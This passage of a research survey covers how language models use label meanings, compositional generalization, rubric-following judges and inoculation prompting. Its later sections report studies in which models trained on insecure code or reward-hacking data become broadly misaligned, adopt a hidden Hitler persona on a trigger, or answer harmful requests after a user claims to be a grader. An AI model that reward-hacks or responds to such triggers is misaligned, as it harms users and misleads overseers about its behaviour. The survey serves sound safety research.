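Koa-decision's tokens have no meaning of their own, and swapping one for another hardly affects accuracy. The model still depends on the words beside each token, although the replacement test alone would suggest that it treats its labels as opaque indices. If a developer swapped the descriptions of "complain" and "apologise" but not the tokens, a model that used the descriptions would swap its answers. A model can therefore use the meaning a label has been given even when the choice of label string hardly matters.

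An opaque-label control therefore has to remove any written definition as well as the original word. In the earlier example of paid film reviews, the code K3 gave the model no information about what to write. If the prompt defined K3 as marking reviews by critics whom nobody paid, the code would carry the same information as the label "paid by nobody".

However, the model still has to read the words in the definition in their usual sense. Training with arbitrary labels therefore has to teach a model to ignore a word's ordinary meaning when the word is used as a label, but not when it appears in a definition.

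Models without such training often ignore a definition that conflicts with the label. Mishra and colleagues reassigned the definitions in three sets of instructions for classifying political texts, so that the definition of one kind of protest might appear under the name of another. On news reports of protests, a Mistral model with 7 billion weights followed the new definition 10.8% of the time and kept the original label 55.8% of the time. When it sorted texts into 49 categories of party policy, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%.

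Across two models and three datasets, ordinary fine-tuning raised agreement with the original labels by 4.6 to 29.4 points. Agreement with the reassigned definitions clearly increased in only one of the six cases, by 2 points. Examples relabelled to match the new definitions changed the answers much more.

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, that models generally follow an explicit definition over what they had learned before. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Small details of a test can also affect the results. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), some definitions still mentioned the original label names after the researchers had changed the labels, which could mislead even a model that followed the definitions closely.

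Developers can also train a model on examples where the correct answer depends on the definition in the prompt. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a safety classifier whose prompt lists the kinds of content to flag. Its developers shuffled the category numbers, and sometimes removed from the prompt every category that a text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs each training image with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it. A model that used only the image would get one of the two wrong.

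### Does the training make descriptions less useful?

A model trained to set aside the usual meanings of words might also respond less to a description given without examples. Researchers have only partly tested this. Wei and colleagues tested their models without examples on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the largest drop was 1.7 points, which is within the test's normal variation. But MMLU mainly measures knowledge and doesn't test whether a model can apply the description of an unfamiliar label.

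The speech study's prompts without examples come closest to a direct test. On tasks it had trained on, the model trained with permuted definitions scored 46.4 for sentiment and 14.1 for bank calls, compared with 61.1 and 38.0 after regular fine-tuning. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since regular fine-tuning lets a model memorise what each class name stands for. But the model trained with permuted definitions scored lower even though its prompt gave the correct definitions.

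Agrawal and Ganapathy found no such loss on unseen tasks, although most of the scores without examples were too low to fall much. Replacing the class names with arbitrary ones in training had mixed effects on these tasks. Compared with regular fine-tuning, it raised the score by 8.3 points on sentiment and lowered it by 3.8 on named entities.

*GoLLIE* gives better evidence that a model can be trained with hidden label names without getting worse at using descriptions. Sainz and colleagues trained a model to find names and events in text by following written guidelines, and sometimes replaced the class names with placeholders so that the model had to read the guidelines. On unseen datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt, it averaged an F1 score of 55.3, compared with 42.3 for a model trained without guidelines. A version trained without the placeholders scored 54.6, which was not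 significantly different from 55.3. Hiding the names therefore did no visible harm, but nearly all of the gain came from the guidelines.

*GoLLIE*'s results may differ from those of symbol tuning because its training included definitions throughout, so the model kept training on them even while some labels were arbitrary. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) also suggests that the two abilities can coexist. It describes training methods that let a model learn to use completely new tokens from context while keeping what it has stored about familiar ones.

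None of these experiments covers condition labels, such as the held-out descriptions of an evaluator that some alignment methods use. A direct test would train copies of one model with normal labels, with arbitrary labels, and with arbitrary labels plus definitions. It would then give each copy either a description of a standard absent from its training or a nonsense label that was also absent, with no examples in either case.

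## 2018 to 2026: applying known words in new combinations

A label can be new even when every word in it is familiar. A model's training data may include "reviewer", "paid" and "anonymous" many times, and the model may still misapply a phrase that combines them. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle such a phrase correctly from the meanings of its parts.

### A grid with one empty cell

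Suppose a film deserves 5 out of 10, and a developer trains a model to predict the scores that different reviewers would give it. Each condition label says whether the studio pays the reviewer and whether the reviewer knows which studio made the film. The training data covers three of the four combinations:

| | Reviewer knows the studio | Reviewer doesn't know the studio |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 5 | 5 |
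| Paid by the studio | 8 | not in training |

A model that treats each whole label as an opaque index has no basis for filling the empty cell.

A model that adds up the effects of words predicts 8. In training, payment raised the score by 3 and hiding the studio changed nothing, so the sum is 5 + 3 + 0. In general, such a model computes

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two parts of the label. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) proves that kernel models, which predict from a new input's similarity to the training examples, can only form sums like this for an unseen pair if their inputs represent the two parts separately. They can learn a correction for each pair they have seen, but they have none for a new pair.

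A fully compositional model predicts 5, because a reviewer who doesn't know whose film it is can't favour the studio that pays. The three trained cells don't show this interaction, so the model has to infer it from the words' meanings.

Adding up the effects of each word is often good enough. If payment makes a review kinder and expertise makes it longer, the sum for a paid expert is a long, kind review, which is correct. An additive model doesn't need English to do this, because it would learn the same effects if codes such as "K1" and "K2" consistently replaced "paid" and "unpaid". Success on a new combination therefore only counts as evidence that a model uses word meaning if adding the effects would give the wrong answer, or if the model does worse when a code replaces each word.

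### Networks that had to learn every word from scratch

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Lake and Baroni tested networks on new combinations of known words using SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands built from 13 words. The networks had to translate each command into actions, so "jump left" became a left turn and a jump, and "jump thrice" became three jumps. The networks had no pretraining, so they learned all 13 words from SCAN itself.

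After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on "jump" only as a one-word command, along with other commands such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". On new commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right.

On the same test with "turn left", the networks scored about 90%. Commands such as "walk left" also produce a left turn, so their training had already included that action within longer sequences. For "jump", they needed examples of the combinations themselves, which someone who understood "twice" would not need. Accuracy was 38.3% after training with 8 different combined "jump" commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

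Even the network that did well with "turn left" hadn't learned a simple rule. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

The "jump" test is arguably unfair, since the training data didn't show that jumping was the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni raise this point themselves, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up that tested the networks on new combinations of words they already knew from other combinations, such as "jump around right". The networks did considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks hadn't learned compositionally.

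Pretraining exposes a language model to "jump" in many sentences, so the model starts with the evidence these networks lacked. We therefore can't infer much about current models from the networks' failure.

### Control codes in new combinations

Text generators that take several condition labels at once allow a more direct test of the grid. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) gave dialogue models one label for emotion and another for the type of remark, such as a question. A model using control codes produced the right emotion 71.3% of the time and the right type of remark 43.2% of the time on combinations from training. On new combinations, the figures fell to 67.3% and 33.5%. This model got the type of remark right more often than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar combinations but less often on new ones, which suggests that it had partly memorised the pairs. A method designed to handle new combinations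 lost less than half a percentage point on each measure.

Writing the labels as ordinary English doesn't guarantee success either. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) trained models on written commands for topic and length, but left out the length commands for one topic, such as sports. One model could still control the length of sports articles almost as well as that of other articles, while another did much worse and wrote poor text. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, found that existing methods generally did noticeably worse on new combinations.

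Training on a wider range of combinations can greatly improve a model's accuracy on new ones. When Lake and Baroni trained on 2% of the SCAN commands, accuracy on the others was about 54%. With 4% of the commands and the same total amount of training, it was about 93%. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. Adding combinations helped more than adding images of each combination, and with 75% of the colour and shape combinations in training, the model drew all the remaining ones correctly. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better with many different labels and a few examples of each. However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work showing that broad coverage isn't always sufficient.

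### What adjectives do to nouns

Many labels consist of an adjective and a noun, such as "unbiased reviewer", and adjectives don't all combine with nouns in the same way. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) points out that a model can't interpret "fake" in "fake expert" by looking for things that are both fake and experts, because a fake expert usually isn't an expert. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) found that language models can extend judgments about whether, for example, a fake expert is an expert to new adjective-noun pairs, but their answers don't match the full range of human judgments.

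In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave three tests to twelve models with 2 to 14 billion weights. They avoided SCAN partly because pretraining text probably already covers the kind of English SCAN uses.

In AddOne, the model judges whether a sentence still follows when an adjective is removed. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the police arrested an alleged thief" doesn't imply that they arrested a thief. PLANE tests inferences like the ones about red cars and small elephants. CompComb compares how close two words are to a noun, for example whether "trenchcoat" or "turncoat" is closer to "coat".

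The scores varied widely, and larger or instruction-tuned models often did worse. On CompComb, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model scored 66.7% and the 13-billion-weight version 45.9%, although the test has only 45 items. On AddOne, instruction tuning lowered the score of the smaller Llama 2 model from 78.0 to 18.0.

These drops may reflect the models' tendency to repeat one answer more than their understanding of adjectives. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, the score a model gets by always giving the same answer on a balanced two-answer test. Three scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, which would also fit a model that always gave the same answer, if that answer were correct for about 85% of the items. A model that switched to always giving the other answer would lose most of its AddOne score, even if it understood adjectives as well as before.

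Dhar and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the state at every fifth layer. For CompComb, they checked, for example, whether the model's representation of "coat" was closer to that of "trenchcoat" than to that of "turncoat". The results were consistently above chance and changed little with model size or instruction tuning.

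So the models seem to hold useful information about these phrases that their answers don't reflect. But part of the gap may arise because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of each task and the models were not. Dhar and colleagues also note that they didn't test whether the models use this information when they answer, so a model could represent "unbiased reviewer" accurately and still not write like one.

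### Category words left out of training

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could apply words that were absent from their training for the task. They connected a language model to an image encoder (a network that turns pictures into numbers) that had been trained only on pictures. They kept both fixed and trained only a small network between them.

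The training questions were about specific things, such as "Is there a crow in this image?" They covered more than 1,200 names, but in the strictest version they included none of the 53 broader category words, such as "bird" or "vegetable". The models then had to say whether new pictures contained a bird. Their accuracy was well above chance, while models whose language part had random weights scored close to chance. The link between "crow" and "bird" must therefore have come from pretraining on text.

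Xu and colleagues then scrambled the names in two ways. In one version, they swapped names within a category, so that "crow" might go with pictures of penguins and "cardinal" with pictures of eagles. In the other, they swapped names across categories, so that "crow" might go with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus. The test followed the new names, which means that a kayak counted as a bird if training had called it a crow. With an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and no category words in training, the results were:

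| Names in training | Macro-F1 on category words |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.4 |
| Swapped within categories | 79.8 |
| Swapped across categories | 50.0 |
| Always giving the more common answer | 39.2 |

Swapping names within categories did not lower the model's score, but swapping them across categories reduced it to about what random yes-or-no answers would get. If the model had only applied the rule that a crow is a bird, neither kind of swap should have lowered the score. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to visual similarity between the pictures. Under the original names, the pictures in a category look fairly alike, and swapping names within the category preserves this. Swapping across categories cut the average similarity from 0.27 to 0.12. Transfer seems to have required both a known relation between the words and some visible similarity between the examples.

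Swapping names within categories is a fairly easy test, though, because pictures of birds still have the names of birds. In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues exchanged the names of whole categories, so that school supplies had the names of birds and vice versa. The pictures under each category word still looked alike, but the correct answers changed. The model scored 51.5 with the exchange and 57.5 without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Always giving one answer would score only 34.7, but random answers would score around 50, so this is weak evidence that the model learned to call school supplies birds.

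The language model's weights also stayed fixed, so training couldn't damage the information they encoded about crows and birds. Ordinary fine-tuning changes those weights and might not produce the same transfer.

If condition labels work similarly, the meaning of a label won't be enough unless the texts under related labels share a feature the model can detect. For example, a model is unlikely to learn what "paid by the studio" implies for a review if the paid reviews in its training data have no common slant.

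### Judging by principles that are new to the model

A reward model scores another model's responses, often to provide the reward in fine-tuning. Most reward models learn a single standard from examples of what people prefer. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained one to apply whatever principle its prompt contained, such as a preference for clear and concise language without jargon. They wrote 200 principles, used 150 for training and kept the other 50 for testing. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that a model ranked correctly under the unseen principles:

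| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, the same model after training | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything without principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning at test time | 73.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

Training on some principles helped the model apply others, but the version given no principles still ranked 67.4% of the pairs correctly, perhaps because some responses are better by almost any standard. The written principles added roughly 14.5 points. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also biased in GPT-4.1's favour, because it was one of four models whose combined judgments supplied the correct rankings. People then checked those rankings.

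The test principles may also have been fairly familiar to the model, since they came from the same collection as the training principles and covered the same five areas: content, structure, tone, logic and style. A new principle might combine brevity, warmth and detail differently, but the model had practised judging qualities like these.

In more recent tests, LLM judges often fail when a rubric is unusual. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers and left the answers unchanged. The judge's verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some failures may come from badly written reversals.

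Stronger judges do better, but the usual meaning of a score still affects them. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scoring scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and converted the scores back afterwards. They also ran each judge twice on the normal scale to see how often it agreed with itself. When scoring summaries, GPT-5.4 agreed with its first score 86.2% of the time on the repeat and 81.9% after the reversal. For Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 97.7% and 80.8%. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and test. On four of the five tests, agreement fell more for a Qwen model with 122 billion weights than for one with 27 billion.

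Judges can also combine familiar criteria in the wrong way. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a response could win only if it was at least as good as the other on each of five yes-or-no criteria and better on one or more. If the criteria conflicted, the judge was supposed to defer. In 577 cases, a judge picked a winner that the rule didn't support and picked it again when the responses were swapped. Every time, it chose the response that was better on more criteria. The additive model in the film example makes a similar mistake, because it sums the parts when the correct answer depends on how they interact.

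### Synonyms, combinations and stronger degrees

Synonyms should be the easiest kind of new label, since pretrained models represent similar words in similar ways. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) relied on this when turning written feedback into short principles for training reward models. Different people wrote "correctness", "accuracy" or "accuracy of information" for much the same quality, and a pretrained model that measures similarity of meaning could match these phrases. But a model that recognises a synonym may not perform equally well with it, as Webson and Pavlick's results with answer words showed.

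New combinations are harder, but writing out intermediate steps can help a lot. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used a test much like the one with "jump". During training, the models saw one operation, such as reversing or rotating, only by itself. Models that wrote out each step could still use it accurately in sequences of nine operations, while models that answered directly did poorly whichever operation it was. RewardAnything's 8-point loss without written reasoning fits this pattern.

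How well a model handles new combinations also depends on how it is trained. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that reinforcement learning worked better than supervised fine-tuning, which tended to overfit the combinations common in training. In the RewardAnything experiment, the model was less accurate after supervised fine-tuning than before it.

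There is less evidence on whether models can apply a degree more extreme than any in their training data, such as "completely impartial" after examples of slight and strong bias. Degree words are hard to train on because people disagree about what words like "slightly" and "moderately" mean. For this reason, Wang and colleagues left out principles that a response only partly met, so their reward models learned yes-or-no judgments instead.

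Longer sequences offer a rough comparison. Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions, and the best network got 20.8% right when commands needed 24 to 48. The language models that wrote out their steps handled long sequences well after training on chains of three to five operations, but those trained only on single operations got worse as sequences grew longer. But length is easier to extend than a quality like impartiality, because each further step repeats something the model has already done.

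Harris and colleagues tested degree more directly in one of their experiments on evaluation-conditioned training, where the label "0%" described an evaluator less open to suggestion than any in training. Six of nine training runs produced a model that responded strongly to such labels.

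## 2025 and 2026: do training-time instructions work by meaning or as triggers?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. In 2025, Betley and others trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code, although users hadn't asked for it and the answers gave no warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

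The effect depended on how the training prompts described the task. In a comparison run, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on these examples showed no broad misalignment in the original tests.

Inoculation prompting uses this effect on purpose. When training data contains an unwanted trait, a developer adds an instruction requesting that trait to the prompts and leaves the responses unchanged. The developer removes the instruction after training, and the model then shows the trait less often than if it had been trained without the instruction. The instruction is a condition label because it gives the model information about the response that follows. But the label is absent when people use the model, so it matters only through its effect on what the model learned.

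### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried the method on harmless traits. They rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. The researchers repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" as the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often wrote in capitals. When they trained it with an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary lower-case letters.

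Tan and colleagues also added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The first contained insecure code, the second contained reward hacking (exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task), and the third contained only odd tastes in art, music and books, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

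Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models could still learn useful skills this way. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on Python solutions that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Their instructions asked for code that works only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every solution it trained on was hard-coded. They think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those solutions.

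MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic used the method in production reinforcement learning in 2025. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it substantially reduced emergent misalignment there. Developers using the method might tell a model that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks, so that hacking doesn't violate its prompt.

Saying somewhere in the training data that reward hacking is acceptable may not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites work by Jose and Stastny in which a model trained on documents that presented hacking as acceptable still developed emergent misalignment once it had learned to hack.

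### Two explanations

The instruction's meaning could be what protects the model. If the prompt asks for malice, a malicious response is what the model already expects, so training has little left to change. If the model gives a training response the probability $p$, training pushes up the response's raw score in proportion to

$$1 - p$$

With no instruction, the model might give a malicious response a probability of 2%, so the push is 0.98. If the instruction raises the probability to 60%, the push falls to 0.40. A real response has many tokens, but the same reasoning applies to each. *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement from the groups behind the two 2025 papers, similarly proposes that if the prompt already brings out the behaviour, there is less pressure on the model to make it a general habit.

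The instruction could also work as a trigger. The model would then learn the bad behaviour as thoroughly as it would without it, but only for prompts that contain the instruction. The instruction's meaning would not matter, so a random string would work equally well.

Both explanations predict good behaviour once the developer removes the instruction, so the basic result can't tell them apart. They differ on other tests:

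| Test | If meaning protects the model | If the prompt is only a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Train with an irrelevant or random prompt | Little protection | Full protection |
| Look for the skills and habits worth keeping | They appear without the prompt | They need the prompt too |
| Train with thousands of paraphrases | About the same protection | Less protection |
| Test the finished model with other prompts | Bad behaviour returns only if the prompt would also cause it in an untrained model | Bad behaviour returns with prompts that resemble the trigger, whatever they mean |

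### Neutral and random prompts

Training with an irrelevant prompt is a version of the opaque-label control. In training on the insecure code, Tan and colleagues used one instruction to tell the model that the code it writes often has a subtle error. For comparison, they tried a meaningless trigger string and a placebo instruction of nearly the same length and form, which was only that users often ask for code. The instruction about errors prevented most of the emergent misalignment, as the one about malice had, but the placebo and the trigger string did not.

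Wichers and colleagues found similar results in other tasks. An instruction not to write C# protected far less against reward hacking than an instruction to hack. They also trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. Telling the model during training that such reviews score higher kept it from relying on this false pattern later. Telling it that reviews about shoe size score higher worked much less well.

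In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence against a pure trigger. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on "evil" responses, and a judge model scored how evil its answers were from 0 to 100. The model scored about 92 without protection and about 32 with inoculation prompts that asked for evil, drawn from a set of three, a reduction of about 65%. Single prompts made of random sentences lowered the score by only 3%, and neutral instructions by 5%, so the mere presence of a fixed prompt had little effect in this experiment.

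Scores ranged from 12 to 84 across prompts that asked for a different bad trait, flattery. A prompt may not have to name the exact trait, as long as it makes bad behaviour in general more likely.

Grant and colleagues also confirmed that inoculation prompts make evil responses more probable, as the meaning-based explanation requires. They measured how strongly training pushed the model's internal state in a direction associated with evil. Inoculation prompts brought this push close to zero, while neutral prompts didn't. But inoculation prompts still protected the model when the researchers removed that part of the training signal, so the smaller push can't fully explain the protection.

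### Meaning that the model learned earlier

A string can also acquire a useful meaning through training. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model to answer in capitals when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish text in capitals, with either sentence as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" reduced how much the model learned to speak Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

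The ordinary meaning of "Bob" has nothing to do with Spanish, so the protection must depend on what the model already does when it sees the words. A developer can create the semantic prior that an inoculation prompt needs.

Wichers and colleagues propose testing several candidate inoculation prompts before training and keeping the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it later protected the model was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the model hack before fine-tuning, but they still protected it better than unrelated instructions did. That model had only been pretrained and didn't yet follow instructions, but it may have learned to during fine-tuning.

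Small changes in the wording of instructions can matter as much as they did for answer words. Tan and colleagues found that, with the insecure code, instructions that mentioned malice prevented almost all emergent misalignment, while instructions that mentioned only evil were somewhat less effective. Wichers and colleagues found a larger difference in a test of flattery, where the training data always praised the user's solution to a maths problem. The inoculation prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

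Very general instructions can fail too. In the discussion below *Inoculation prompting*, one of the researchers reports that telling a model to get reward by any means works less well than describing the particular hack, probably because the models couldn't infer which behaviour the general instruction implied. An instruction a person would understand may therefore give little protection if the model can't yet act on it.

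### When irrelevant prompts also work

Other experiments give the trigger explanation more support. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated and extended seven of the earlier set-ups. They call a behaviour conditionalized to a pattern if it is much stronger with prompts that contain the pattern than with a varied set of prompts that don't.

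Their irrelevant prompts included a remark about Venus and a sentence introducing the model as a perfume designer in New York. These prompts didn't bring out the traits before training. The table shows how far they reduced at least one trait after training, and whether ordinary inoculation prompts also reduced the trait that the researchers wanted to keep:

| Training data | Effect of irrelevant prompts | Loss of the trait to keep under inoculation |
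|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | None, or the opposite | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong |
| Reward hacking in chat | Moderate | Strong |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hard-coded Python solutions | Unclear | Unclear |

For medical advice, code and reward hacking, the trait to keep was the narrow behaviour in the data, and the trait to remove was emergent misalignment.

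The last column is hard to explain by meaning alone. An instruction to be playful should not stop the model from learning French, but the finished model was less playful and used less French. Grant and colleagues found a similar loss when they rewrote their evil responses in capital letters. Without inoculation prompts, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. With their three inoculation prompts, the figure fell to 54.8%, although none of the prompts mentioned capitals.

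Irrelevant prompts had little effect in Grant and colleagues' experiment and more in these. One likely reason is that Grant and colleagues' test was closer to the training data: they trained on evil answers and then tested for evil answers. Riché and Warncke often tested for emergent misalignment, which is a side effect of the training, and a small change of prompt may weaken side effects first. For example, they found that replacing one ordinary system prompt with another between training and testing was enough to lower emergent misalignment.

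Grant and colleagues also saw signs of this. When they changed the system prompt for the test, most of the evil behavior that had remained after inoculation disappeared, and the scores of several models trained with irrelevant prompts fell too.

A model's misalignment can also come to depend on the type of prompt without any added instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. In the usual tests, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but when the system prompt told it to fill in a code template, 25% were. The helpful chat evidently taught the model to behave well in chats, but not in prompts that looked like coding.

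Some prompts protect a model simply because they leave it nothing to learn, good or bad. If an instruction describes exactly what the training data contains, the model may already follow it perfectly. Riché and Warncke suspect that this partly explains why instructions such as one to write insecure code work. This explanation follows from the same arithmetic as the one based on meaning, but the effect wouldn't give a developer the selective learning that the method is meant to provide.

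Riché and Warncke couldn't work out how much of the effect comes from conditionalization, and their results are rough, with one training run per data point. They still think that inoculation prompting, where it works well, mainly affects the unwanted trait. They suggest that a relevant instruction helps because the model already behaves differently when its prompt requests malice, and training can quickly widen that difference instead of changing how the model behaves everywhere. If so, the instruction becomes a trigger because of what it means.

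### Training with thousands of paraphrases

Riché and Warncke replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, because varying the wording should weaken any tie between the model's behaviour and one exact sentence. A model that had learned only to react to a fixed string would then show all its trained behaviours without the prompt, while a model that used the prompt's meaning should still learn selectively.

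Paraphrasing the prompt worked as a developer would hope for two pairs of styles. In one pair, the researchers wanted to keep French but not capital letters. A single fixed prompt suppressed the French almost completely, while paraphrases restored the French and still suppressed the capitals.

In most of the other set-ups, however, the unwanted trait came back as well. With insecure code, the paraphrases gave no protection against emergent misalignment, and with bad medical advice they gave only slight protection.

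Grant and colleagues found that a single fixed prompt prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. Using more prompts protected the model less, even when there were only a few. In a test of flattery, the model scored 94 without protection, 41 with three alternating prompts, and 6 on average with a single prompt.

These results count against the idea that the instructions work by meaning alone, since the paraphrases ask for the same thing as the original. But they don't prove that a trigger explains the whole difference. Some paraphrases may bring out the behaviour less strongly than the original, just as "Respond" worked less well than "Behave". A model may also need more training to link a behaviour to a varied set of sentences, and learn the behaviour more generally in the meantime. A fairer test would use paraphrases that all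 bring out the behaviour equally well before training.

### Which prompts bring the behaviour back?

A trigger used in training should still work afterwards if someone puts it back in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with data that gives a model the persona of Adolf Hitler. The data mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 personal questions answered from Hitler's biography, such as a question about his favourite composer, answered with Wagner. The 90 questions also ask for an unusual answer format. Models trained on this data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format.

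The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It worked in nine of ten training runs, and seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time without the prompt. When the researchers put it back, the figure rose to nearly 100%, far above the rate for models that had never had the prompt. Training had made the persona stronger when the instruction was present, as one would expect of a trigger.

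Other prompts also brought the persona back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back too, even though it means the opposite of the original instruction.

The researchers found the same kind of problem after training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious, evil assistant. Harmless system prompts, such as one calling the model a truth-seeking AI, then led to misaligned answers. They had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a model trained on secure code. The comparison matters because a prompt that requests malice could make even a model without this training misbehave, so bad answers to it wouldn't prove that training had hidden anything.

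Dubiński and colleagues also returned to the models trained on conversations in which users asked for insecure code for legitimate purposes. When a test question came with a note about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, even though the note said the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

The models could still have used part of the instructions' meaning and failed in this way. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" concerns the same subject as the original instruction and uses many of the same words, so a model that responds to the subject of a sentence but not to the word "never" would treat the two alike. Evaluation-conditioned training could have the same problem, because the label "UNBIASED" has nearly the same form as the labels for biased evaluators.

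A trigger can work by meaning, in a broad sense, even when its words are new. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. No recipe had mentioned that industry, so the model must have connected it with fish.

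*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that similarity of wording to the inoculation prompt only partly predicts which prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back. A prompt is more likely to do so if it puts the model in an internal state like the one the inoculation prompt produces. That would explain why a prompt that shares few words with the inoculation prompt can still trigger the behaviour. But an internal state reflects a prompt's form as well as its meaning, so the finding doesn't show which of the two the model responds to.

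Khursheed and colleagues separate the effects of meaning and wording more clearly. They mostly study models trained to follow a written constitution, but for this experiment they used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b without that training. Through reinforcement learning, the model learned to answer harmful requests only after an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of its graders. It also answered them after a paraphrase without the original's key words, but did so less often after versions that denied the claim. The trigger therefore depended partly on the paragraph's meaning. However, the result comes from a single training run, and the paragraph gave the model a reason to comply, which a remark about Venus would not.

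The choice of inoculation prompt affects how many other prompts can trigger the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have done, which describes the data much more closely than an instruction about roleplaying. The new instruction suppressed the persona in every training run, and only prompts very close to the original brought it back. Because they compared only two instructions, the researchers treat this result as an illustration rather than a rule.

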